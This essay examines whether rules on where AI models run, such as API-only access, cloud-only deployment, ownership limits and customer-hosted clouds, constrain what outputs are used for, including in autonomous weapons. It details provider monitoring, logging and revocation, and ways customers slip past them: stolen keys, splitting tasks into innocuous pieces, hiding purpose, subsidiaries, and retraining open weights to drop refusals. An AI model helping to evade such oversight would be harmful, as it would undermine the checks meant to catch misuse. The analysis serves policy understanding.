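# Do restrictions on where an AI model runs limit what its outputs are used for?

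## What deployment-location restrictions are and what they are meant to prevent

A deployment-location restriction is a rule about where an AI model may run or where people may access it from. For example, AI companies may keep a model on servers that they or a cloud partner control, refuse customers from certain countries, or promise that the model will never run on board a drone or vehicle. Some companies present these rules as protection against harmful uses, including autonomous weapons. But even if the model stays in a data centre, it sends text or code to the customer's software, which can store it, edit it, pass it to another program or act on it, often on machines the AI company knows nothing about.

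A trained model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training. Inference means running the model on an input to get an output. Anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can do inference, and can also alter the model by training it further. The provider is the company that runs the model and answers requests, which customers' software sends through an API (application programming interface). In hosted inference, the model sits on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls, and users receive only outputs.

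*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes hosted inference from the user's side as a hidden procedure that takes in text and returns text. The procedure may involve several models, with processing before and after them. The provider can put its safety stack there, which is the refusal training, classifiers (programs that flag or block suspect text), logging and human review that it applies to a model. An open-weight model comes with its complete weights and enough code to run it on any input. Its users need no connection to the developer, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit where data must stay on the premises or the internet is unreliable. If the model is small enough, they can run it on an edge device, a machine that computes where it acts, such as a phone, a vehicle or a drone.

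### From a request to its effect

Suppose a property company uses a hosted model to draft inspection reports. An inspector notes in a phone app that the handrail on the second-floor stairs is loose and two bolts are missing. The app comes from an integrator, a company that builds a provider's model into a product for another customer. The app adds instructions to these notes and sends everything through the API as a request. The model, running in a data centre, returns its output, a tidy report.

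A second program, bought from a different supplier, reads the report, opens a work order for the handrail and assigns it to a repair crew. This program is a downstream system, meaning any software, machine or organisation that receives an output and acts on it. The crew mends the handrail the next morning. The mended handrail is the effect and also the output's end use, meaning what the output finally helped to bring about.

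The provider's servers only received the notes and produced the report. They received nothing about the work order or the crew unless the integrator mentioned them in the request. If the second program had filed the report unread, or used it to justify closing the building, the request and the output might not have changed. The phone is an edge device, but no model runs on it, so the whole chain complies with a rule that keeps the model in the cloud.

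### Why developers began to keep models on servers

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 is an early case of a developer offering a model through an API instead of publishing it. The company had worried about malicious use of its previous model, GPT-2, and at first published only the smaller versions. When it launched its API in June 2020, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models behind it. First, sales would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations apart from big companies could have used the weights, and an API would make them available to smaller firms. Third, an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. The company said that because it found downstream uses hard to predict, "it feels inherently safer" to start with narrow access and broaden it than to publish a model and be unable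 to adjust access later.

OpenAI's claim was fairly modest. It said that it could not foresee the uses and wanted to be able to change its mind, not that it could track what happened to an output. It also did much more than host the model. Before a developer's application could go live, OpenAI reviewed it, asking how open-ended and risky it was, who its end users were and what the developer planned to do about misuse. It listed designs that it considered safer, such as keeping a human in the loop, filtering content and limiting the length of outputs. It promised to cut off uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). OpenAI learned much of what it knew about end use from this process by asking the customer. Because it ran the servers, it could enforce its decisions by denying access to developers who failed the review.

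Two years later, Shevlane (2022) set out a general theory in *Structured Access*, arguing that developers were wrong to frame their debate around which research to publish and which to withhold. A model's weights are information that people can copy and inspect, but they are also a tool. A developer can let people use the tool in limited ways without giving them the weights. Shevlane called this approach structured access. It aims to prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and to stop users from getting around these limits by modifying or reproducing the system.

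He argues against relying on selective publication because, with "how to" knowledge, users either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it for anything. He cites DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they were concerned about offensive outputs. Users could generate no text unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. Publication is also irreversible, and a recipient can pass the files on.

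The two aims call for different controls, and hosting helps one more than the other. It most directly helps Shevlane's "modification and reproduction controls", because a user with no local copy has nothing to retrain or strip of its safety features. A user can still train a new model on a hosted model's outputs, now usually called distillation, and Shevlane suggests query quotas as a check on this. His "use controls" govern who may use a system and for what. Some are built into the software, while others are procedural. For example, a developer who doesn't want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away anyone with that purpose, instead of removing medicine from the training data. Hosting allows more procedural controls, because the provider can monitor requests, block accounts, limit queries and revise the rules later.

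Shevlane saw that applications would stand between the provider and the end user. He imagined a developer who uses GPT-3 to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. He argued that the provider, which reads the prompts, could "in theory" notice if the developer loosened that restriction. This argument is reasonable for requests, but it does not extend to what happens to the bot's answers. The controls he describes act on the model, the interface or the choice of user, so their effect on end use depends on how much of that use is visible at one of those points. He also conceded that some products, such as autonomous vehicles, cannot depend on the cloud because they will not always have a strong connection.

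### Four arrangements and who controls them

The practice has since split into several easily confused arrangements, which differ in who controls the hardware, who holds the logs and who runs the safeguards.

| Arrangement | What the rule fixes | Hardware | Logs | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-only access | Customers receive outputs, never weights | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider or its cloud partner | Provider, sometimes with the cloud partner's own checks |
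| Cloud-only deployment | The model runs in data centres, never on edge devices | Whoever operates the data centre | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Country or ownership limits | Who may be a customer, by location or by owner | As under the hosting arrangement in use | As under the hosting arrangement in use | As under the hosting arrangement in use, plus rules on eligibility |
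| Hosting in a customer's own secure cloud | The model runs inside the customer's security boundary | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Refusal training travels with the weights; other safeguards depend on what the customer installs |

Under API-only access, the model's developer may not see everything, because another company often stands between it and the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service named Bedrock, and in June 2026 it began to offer Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 there. At launch, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers had to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, keep them for 30 days, and have people review some of them. For every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside AWS. The rule changed within months,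 although customers had API-only access throughout. AWS's *Data retention* now states that AWS itself keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, carries out any human review, and shares nothing with the model's developer. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS also runs automated checks for violations and reserves the right to suspend a customer's access.

The same launch also showed a developer using the power OpenAI had wanted to keep in 2020, the power to cut off access after release. InfoQ reported that three days after Fable 5 appeared, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US export control directive. Access has since returned. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have recalled them.

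A cloud-only rule does not specify whose data centre the model runs in or who monitors the traffic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which sets out the company's terms with the Pentagon, combines a cloud-only rule with a safety stack that OpenAI runs. A contract could include either promise without the other.

Limits by country or owner restrict who can be a customer and don't affect where the model runs. Anthropic's terms already barred use from certain regions, including China, but companies from those regions kept getting access, for instance through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore extended the ban to organisations controlled by companies from those regions, wherever they operate, including any that such companies own by more than 50%, directly or indirectly. The stated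 concerns were that governments could compel these firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, that the firms could build applications that end up serving foreign militaries, and that they could use distillation to improve their own models. All of these concern what happens after the customer receives an output. Anthropic responded by choosing its customers more strictly, using ownership as a proxy for end use. The proxy may be sensible, but it will miss an eligible customer who passes outputs on.

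A provider gives up the most control when its model runs in a customer's own secure cloud. The best public description of this arrangement comes from a lawsuit. The US government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and a Pentagon memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do that. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it has no further role in deployment and cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The version for national security customers includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the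 monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's usage policy throughout forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the court described that policy as "a purely contractual limit".

The wider dispute is not over. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's parallel challenge, brought under a different statute, on 25 September 2026, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. But in the California case, neither side contested the account of what Anthropic can see and do after it delivers a model.

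### Four things a restriction might bound

A claim that hosting prevents misuse can mean that hosting limits who holds the weights, where the computation happens, what the provider sees, or what the outputs are used for. The arrangements above show that hosting can limit one of these without limiting the others.

API-only access limits who holds the weights. Anyone who holds them can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything, and can keep using it after the developer changes its mind. A cloud-only rule limits where the computation happens. A machine then needs a working connection to get a new output, which constrains any system that must act when the network is down. Neither rule determines what the provider sees. In the Pentagon's case, Claude ran on the customer's systems and Anthropic saw no prompts, and on Bedrock, a company other than the model's developer reviews the traffic.

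End use comes after all of these steps. In the handrail example, a provider could hold the weights, run every computation on its own servers and read every request, and still not learn whether the second program opened a work order. A location rule can limit end use only if location and use are connected in some way. The harmful use may require the weights themselves, because the user has to retrain the model or run it offline. Or someone who reads the request and can refuse it may be able to tell its purpose. That second connection is weaker when the request is as ordinary as an inspector's notes, or when a user splits a task into pieces that each look harmless.

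## What a provider can see and stop when it hosts the model

Suppose a customer sends a hosted model a few hundred ship reports, each giving a vessel's name, type, position, speed and heading. The customer asks for a table of the ships that will come within 20 nautical miles of a harbour in the next six hours, in order of arrival. A port could use the table to assign berths and pilots, and a military targeting cell could use it to choose a ship to attack. The provider can stop the request at several points, and has somewhat different evidence at each.

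### The steps of a hosted request

The request arrives with an API key, a secret string that ties it to a customer's account. Before the model runs, the provider can check whether the account is in good standing, whether the customer comes from a permitted country and whether the customer may use this model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, only approved partners can use Claude Mythos 5.2, while Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available. The provider can still prevent any output at this point, but it knows little beyond who holds the account and what they said when they signed up. It can't be sure who is using the key. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent attempts at misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers.

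An input classifier then scores the text. Some inputs justify a block on their own. OpenAI, for example, scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whatever the sender's purpose, and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even for customers whose data it otherwise does not keep. A list of ships is ordinary data, so a classifier is unlikely to flag it unless the customer has mentioned a harmful use.

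If the request passes, the model may still refuse it, because the provider trained it to turn down certain requests. The model works from the same text as the classifier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives an example from 2025 in its order on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Because Anthropic knew who the customer was, it could then work with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

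Once the model starts to write, an output classifier can check the answer, and the provider can withhold it or cut it off. The answer is slightly better evidence than the request, since a finished answer may show what the customer wanted when the request was vague. This is also the provider's last chance to stop that output, because the customer has a copy once it is delivered.

The provider may learn more when the model works as an agent, choosing actions that software carries out. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists tools that run in the customer's environment for running commands, editing text and operating a computer. The customer's software sends back the results so the model can choose its next action, and those results may show plainly whether someone is booking berths or selecting targets. But the customer controls what its software sends back, and a customer who only asks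 for a table need not send anything further.

The provider can also log the prompt, the output and the classifier's scores. Logging doesn't block a request, but it lets people review the request later with information that did not come with it. If a newspaper reported an attack on one of the ships in the table, for example, an investigator could go back to the log. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators take leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, review the activity and, where the evidence allows, work out who was behind it. Anthropic bans the accounts involved and uses what it has learned to improve its classifiers. The customer still has the table after a ban, which only blocks later requests.

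### What a provider gives up by releasing weights

Users of an open-weight model can skip all of these steps by leaving out the classifiers and retraining the model not to refuse. Hosting prevents users from retraining the model themselves, though they sometimes get round its refusals with cleverly worded requests.

Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can weaken the model's refusals, but the provider runs the training and can inspect the examples or reject the job. OpenAI, which offers this service, may keep fine-tuning data even for customers with a no-retention agreement.

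Hosting also lets a provider change its safeguards for all customers at once. If investigators discover a new way of disguising harmful requests, the provider can apply an updated classifier to every customer's next request. A developer that has released its weights can publish a safer version, but people who want to misuse the model have little reason to install it.

A provider can also revoke an API key. Any program that uses that key to call the model whenever it needs an answer then stops working, whether it is a port's scheduling app or malware. The provider can withdraw a whole service too. When OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026, software that relied on it could no longer use it to generate new videos.

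A customer keeps the outputs it already has when the provider revokes its access. If the ship customer relies on a new table every hour, its information will be out of date by the end of the day. But if it had the model write a program that produces such tables, it can run that program for years. A banned customer may also open an account under another name, or switch to an open-weight model that is good enough for the job. Revocation is therefore most effective against someone who needs a steady supply of new outputs from a model that is hard to replace.

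### Who keeps the record

A provider needs records to review how its model was used, but many large customers don't want it to keep any. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs after it answers, so an investigator has no log to check. The provider can still run classifiers while it handles a request. But OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing safeguards for these customers judge each interaction on its own, so the provider can miss a pattern that is visible only across several requests.

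Anthropic changed its terms for this reason when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its API does not keep conversations with older models by default. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which joined its list of restricted models in November, Anthropic requires 30 days' retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. Under any arrangement, it may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic said the rule would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success". The company still thought retention essential for catching sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

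OpenAI logs API use for up to 30 days by default and still offers zero retention to customers it approves. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Anthropic has since announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and is introducing it in phases. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications.

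| Arrangement in late 2026 | Where prompts and outputs stay | Who can read them after an alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | With OpenAI, normally for up to 30 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | OpenAI keeps nothing except suspected child abuse images | OpenAI, for those images only |
| OpenAI API, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage that the customer controls | The customer; OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity |
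| Claude Fable 5.2, bought from Anthropic | With Anthropic for at least 30 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer |

The two new systems suit a bank that worries about a rogue employee or a stolen key, because the bank wants to know about misuse. They are weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic will send flags directly to the customer, whose staff then decide what to do, and a targeting cell that got an alert about its ship tables would be unlikely to report itself. OpenAI will receive a limited signal and can take enforcement action based on it, but its staff can't look at the table to check whether the alert was right.

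OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a customer for certain models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand, which would also warn a dishonest customer.

Who keeps a record of requests and responses depends on the service and mode the customer uses, as well as on the cloud. Anthropic sells Claude on Google Cloud in two forms. In one, Anthropic manages the service and processes the customer's data, and in the other Google does both. On Bedrock, AWS offers a mode in which it neither stores requests and responses nor shares them with the model's developer. Models that require retention can't run in that mode.

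A location rule can even reduce what the provider keeps. OpenAI requires customers who want their data stored in Japan, or in most other regions outside the United States, to have one of two arrangements that exclude their content from its abuse-monitoring logs, with narrow exceptions for images and files. OpenAI therefore has less to review if one of these customers misuses the model.

### Safeguards that a provider loosens or cannot reach

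Providers sometimes relax their safeguards for customers they trust, accepting requests they would refuse from a stranger. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the usage policy for Anthropic's Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than its commercial policy. It permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Relaxing safeguards this way may be a sensible use of what the provider knows about the customer, but it also makes the provider rely more on the customer's good faith.

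Anthropic could neither read prompts nor switch the model off when it ran on the Pentagon's systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company told an appeals court in April 2026 that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them. The Pentagon can use such tests to check what it is getting, but Anthropic can't learn from them what the Pentagon does with the model.

OpenAI says that for its own classified work it runs and updates the classifiers, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. If this works as described, OpenAI has kept more of a host's ability to see and stop misuse than Anthropic had. Its classifiers can still assess only what passes through the model.

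### Why identical requests get identical treatment

Suppose the safeguards are intact, and the provider runs the model, keeps every log and employs careful reviewers. It must still decide whether to answer using only the account details, the request, any earlier requests and the draft output. Whether a customer breaks the rule "no targeting" also depends on what the customer later does with the table. If the port and the targeting cell give the provider identical information, it must serve both or refuse both. A better classifier doesn't help, because it would use the same information. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because both customers would have the same chance of an answer.

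Computer scientists worked on limits of this kind long before language models. In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a system step by step and halts it just before a violation. He described each run of the system as a sequence of steps, σ, and showed that an enforceable rule must meet three conditions:

- The rule judges each run by itself. There is a test P̂, and the system obeys the rule exactly when P̂(σ) is true for every run σ.
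- A violation can't be undone. If the opening steps τ fail the test, then so does every run that begins with τ.
- A violation shows up after finitely many steps. If σ fails the test, then its first *i* steps already fail it, for some number *i*.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which roughly means they require that some bad thing never happens. Access control is a safety property because it restricts which operations a user may perform on which objects, and the bad thing is an attempt at a forbidden operation. Rules about information flow, which limit what someone can infer from watching a system, are not safety properties. They fail the first condition because whether a run has leaked a secret depends partly on what the system would have done in other runs.

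"Nobody uses the table for targeting" seems to be a safety property, because any history of the table either includes such a use or doesn't, and the use happens at a definite moment. A monitor in the operations room with the power to halt work could, in principle, enforce the rule. The provider's monitor can't, because enforcement also requires receiving every relevant step and being able to stop the system from taking more. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, but no monitor can enforce it because none can stop time from passing.

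*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. One of its examples is a rule against logging in too soon after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure, but it can enforce the rule by blocking logins for a while afterwards. A ban works in much the same way, because a provider that learns of a misuse can't undo it but can refuse the next request. Once the provider has delivered the ship table, it can't prevent the table's first use and usually doesn't observe it either.

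The provider could refuse everyone who sends *x*. Schneider points out that a monitor can enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, although the stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs. The rarer the harmful use, the more harmless customers the provider turns away for each harmful one. If one in every thousand customers who send *x* is a targeting cell, a blanket refusal turns away 999 others for each cell it stops. A provider might accept that where the possible harm is enormous and few people have a legitimate need, but probably not for shipping schedules.

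*Towards Usage Control Models* (Park and Sandhu, 2002), a paper on protecting digital files, draws a related distinction between control on the server and control on the machine that receives a file. On the server, a reference monitor, which every access must pass through, decides who gets the file. If customers may save a copy, they can then use and change it freely. In the paper's example, a bank doesn't care what a customer does with a saved copy of an online statement as long as the bank's own records are safe.

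Their broader term, usage control, covers what happens to the copy, duties that the user must fulfil, and conditions such as the time or place of use. Two years later, Park and Sandhu described checks that continue during use in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*. They said that a provider needs a reference monitor on the customer's machine to control a copy there, and that the monitor must run on hardware and software the provider can trust.

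A provider that hosts a model has something close to usage control over it, because it can check each request, change the conditions and withdraw access at any time. But it has only access control over the output. The ship table is like the saved bank statement in this respect, except that the provider cares what the customer does with the table.

Real requests are seldom identical. A port's request might mention tugs and berths, and a port authority's account looks different from a defence contractor's. Providers want logs because a longer record can separate customers whose single requests look alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. The formal argument applies only to uses that leave the same record with the provider, and it does not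 establish how common those are.

Customers can hide their purpose by leaving it out of their requests, which makes requests for different purposes look more alike. Even when nobody is hiding anything, the provider may be unable to tell different uses apart from its records. For example, a shipping-data company might have the model produce a table once and then sell it to both a port and a military. The provider would see only one request from a legitimate account.

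## Whether cloud-only access keeps a model out of autonomous weapons

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The next day it published some of the terms and argued that the Pentagon could not use the models to power autonomous weapons, partly because they will run in data centres and never on a drone or missile. OpenAI is therefore claiming that, at least for this use, limiting where a model runs also limits what its outputs can be used for.

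### The argument and its premises

OpenAI's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A fully autonomous weapon needs a model that runs on an edge device, in this case the weapon itself.
2. The contract allows OpenAI's models to run only in the cloud.
3. Therefore, OpenAI's models cannot power a fully autonomous weapon under this contract.

OpenAI stated the first premise without defending it. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the likely reasoning. A weapon that makes its own decisions in battle has to make them in real time, and an enemy could easily cut its connection to a distant data centre.

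Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the model a weapon needs on board may not be OpenAI's. A small vision program on the weapon could steer it while a much larger model in a data centre decides where to send it. To rule this out, OpenAI would need a stronger first premise, that every model contributing to the weapon's autonomy must run on the weapon.

The conclusion is also narrower than the promise it is meant to support, OpenAI's published red line that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". People already direct drones from other continents, so a program in a data centre could presumably direct them remotely too.

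### What the contract and Directive 3000.09 require

The contract language OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety protocols. Under the contract, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons". This limit applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same sentence covers other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same authorities. On 2 March OpenAI announced stronger wording on domestic surveillance, but no change to the weapons clause.

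How much the clause forbids depends on when policy requires human control. The clause cites Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If an operator picks out one tank and a drone homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the drone to find and destroy any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous, because a type of vehicle doesn't count as a specific target group. Neither definition depends on where the software runs.

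The directive requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it bans neither. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. Exempt systems include operator-supervised ones that defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

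The phrase about human judgment has been in the policy since 2012, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify it. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee has since tried to clarify it in its June draft of the annual defence bill, which would require that operators can supervise and stop a system and that the system records how it selected targets.

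The directive therefore adds little to OpenAI's clause. An approved autonomous weapon by definition can attack without further intervention by an operator, so the directive can hardly require an operator to approve each target, though other rules might. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, told Jordan Schneider in the interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. He said the human role in using force depends on separate Pentagon guidance and on the law of war, which requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. In Horowitz's account, these rules make people responsible for an attack but do not require them to supervise the weapon until impact. Militaries have used radar-seeking missiles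 that nobody controls after launch since the 1980s.

OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen its obligations to OpenAI by rewriting the directive. But this doesn't add a requirement for human control that was missing at the start.

### How long each weapon function can wait

The first premise is true of only some weapon functions, depending on how much delay each can tolerate and whether it can keep working without a connection.

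Imagine a drone flying at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour. It sends a picture to a hosted model and waits to hear which way to steer. Suppose the data spends 0.1 seconds on the network in total and the model takes 1 second to answer. The distance the drone covers before it gets the reply is its speed multiplied by the delay:

30 m/s × 1.1 s = 33 m

An on-board program that processes each picture in 0.05 seconds would reduce this distance to 1.5 metres. A faster hosted model with a total delay of 0.3 seconds would still leave 9 metres. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a model in a data centre is poorly suited to terminal guidance, the last stage in which a weapon steers itself into its target.

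Losing the connection is a harder problem than delay because faster models don't solve it. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers the last kilometre in about 33 seconds, enough time for 30 exchanges with the hosted model. If an enemy jams the radio link for the final 10 seconds, the drone has to fly 300 metres with no new instructions. Horowitz said Russian jamming cut Ukrainian pilots off from their drones so often that some Ukrainian weapons can now finish the last kilometre alone. One such drone, the Bumblebee, can complete an attack once a human has chosen the target, according to Transformer. That would make it semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

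Target selection can happen on the weapon or long before launch. Horowitz described a munition that flies to an area, compares images with what it has learned about one type of tank, and attacks when it finds a match. If the munition has to work under jamming, the model that makes the match must be on board. A specialised image classifier can do this, so the weapon doesn't need a large language model. Transformer reports that drones of the kind used in Ukraine often run a vision model on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, and do everything else in the cloud.

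A model can also select targets by sorting surveillance reports and ranking sites to attack, and much longer delays are acceptable for this work. If the sites are bridges and fuel depots, an answer that takes ten minutes is about as good as one that takes a second. The customer can still use the list if the connection fails after it arrives. Lists of moving targets go out of date faster, since a lorry travelling at 15 metres per second could be 9 kilometres away after ten minutes.

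Such a list also provides a counterexample to OpenAI's first premise. Software could pass the coordinates of the top-ranked depot straight to a missile, which would fly there without anyone checking the choice. The missile itself would need no AI model. The whole system would select and engage a target without an operator, even though the model that made the selection ran only in the data centre. A cloud-only rule would not stop anyone from building this, though the Pentagon's rules and its commanders' caution may well do so.

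Swarm tasking means turning a commander's order into instructions for a group of drones. In early 2026 the Pentagon ran a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*, OpenAI was on a team led by Applied Intuition, which makes software for autonomous vehicles. OpenAI's models were to translate voice commands into digital instructions. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* describes a similar but unsuccessful bid from Anthropic. Under that proposal, Claude would have translated spoken orders and coordinated the drones, but not made targeting or weapons decisions. Humans could have monitored the system and shut it down.

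Neither company's role requires a model running on the drones. A delay of about a second matters little when a commander is giving an order to a whole group, and the drones can continue with their last instructions if they lose contact. Coordinating them throughout an attack would be harder from a data centre, because each change of plan needs a working link. A cloud model is therefore less useful the more often the swarm needs new orders.

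In missile defence, the problem is delay rather than jamming. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Pirate Wires that AI might distinguish a missile from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire based on the missile's trajectory. A battery on the ground can use a cable connection, which an enemy can't jam by radio. But an incoming missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second covers 1.1 kilometres during a 1.1-second exchange with a hosted model. Such a model could perhaps help with early tracking, when there is time to wait, but probably not in the last few seconds.

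Mission planning, such as working out routes and timings, is usually slow enough for a hosted model to take part. Writing software for the weapon is even less sensitive to delay. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that the Pentagon has begun to regulate this kind of work, with guidance that took effect on 8 September. If a hosted model writes a navigation program and engineers install it on a drone, the program runs there without further contact with the model. An on-board model trained on a hosted model's outputs also runs without further contact. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test a weapon's software in both cases, but that requirement applies wherever the code was written.

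### Whether the cloud and the weapon are separate

Anthropic considered a cloud-only arrangement for Pentagon work before OpenAI did. According to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*, someone suggested during Anthropic's negotiations that the Pentagon could promise to keep Claude in the cloud and out of weapons. Claude might then synthesise intelligence before an operation, but it would not make decisions to kill. A person familiar with the talks told the magazine that Anthropic found this unsatisfactory.

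Anthropic reportedly reasoned that the line between cloud and edge had become "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can now belong to mesh networks, in which machines pass data to one another, and these networks can include data centres. Designers make sure drones can operate on their own, but a military will want to keep them connected to the most powerful models whenever possible, because they perform better that way.

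OpenAI's argument that cloud-only access keeps its models out of autonomous weapons has a gap. A drone could take advice from a large hosted model while connected and use a small on-board model when the connection fails. The hosted model would affect which targets the drone attacks, even though the drone could fly and fire without it, and OpenAI could still correctly say that none of its models were on board.

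*How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026), an article in The Verge, reports a related objection from a source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies. The source said that even if a local machine makes most of the final decisions to kill, most of the decisions leading up to them involve running powerful algorithms in the cloud. OpenAI's models could contribute to all of those earlier decisions, with no guarantee that a human oversees the final decision.

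A military that expects jamming to cut a weapon's connection can't build one that needs a hosted model in its final seconds. Cloud-only access therefore keeps the model out of some decisions, namely those the weapon makes while disconnected, and these may be the ones a human is least able to supervise. Horowitz was "reasonably sympathetic" to the distinction between cloud and edge for this reason. He said that effective autonomous weapons generally won't have data links, so a cloud-only system "almost by definition" can't power one.

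The Pentagon's definition doesn't support so strong a claim, because it also covers operator-supervised weapons, in which an operator can watch and intervene. Such a weapon may well have a data link, and a link that carries an operator's override could also carry a hosted model's instructions. Whether it does depends on the engineering and on how much jamming the military expects. A drone over a heavily jammed front line may get nothing from the cloud, while one that patrols a border in peacetime may stay connected all day.

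Horowitz also thought that large language models are poorly suited to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has to test its weapons for reliability, and it is hard to know how to test a language model for a use where errors kill people. He doubted that a weapon built around one would pass the Pentagon's review, and said that as far as he knew the Pentagon had not been asking Anthropic to help build such a weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

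If they are right, the danger OpenAI's rule addresses was small to begin with. But poor reliability would keep language models out of these weapons with or without a cloud-only rule, so their absence is not evidence that the rule works. Horowitz limited his judgement to the technology of early 2026, and models have improved quickly since. Weapons already use specialised models. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* cites an August 2026 New York Times report on fully autonomous drones whose machine-learning software runs on Nvidia chips.

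Horowitz worried more about commanders' use of AI than about its use in drones. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System gathers intelligence on a dashboard for senior officers, and such tools may give them increasingly specific recommendations. Officers may trust these recommendations more than they should, a tendency known as automation bias. A cloud-only rule doesn't reduce this risk, because the dashboard can run in a data centre.

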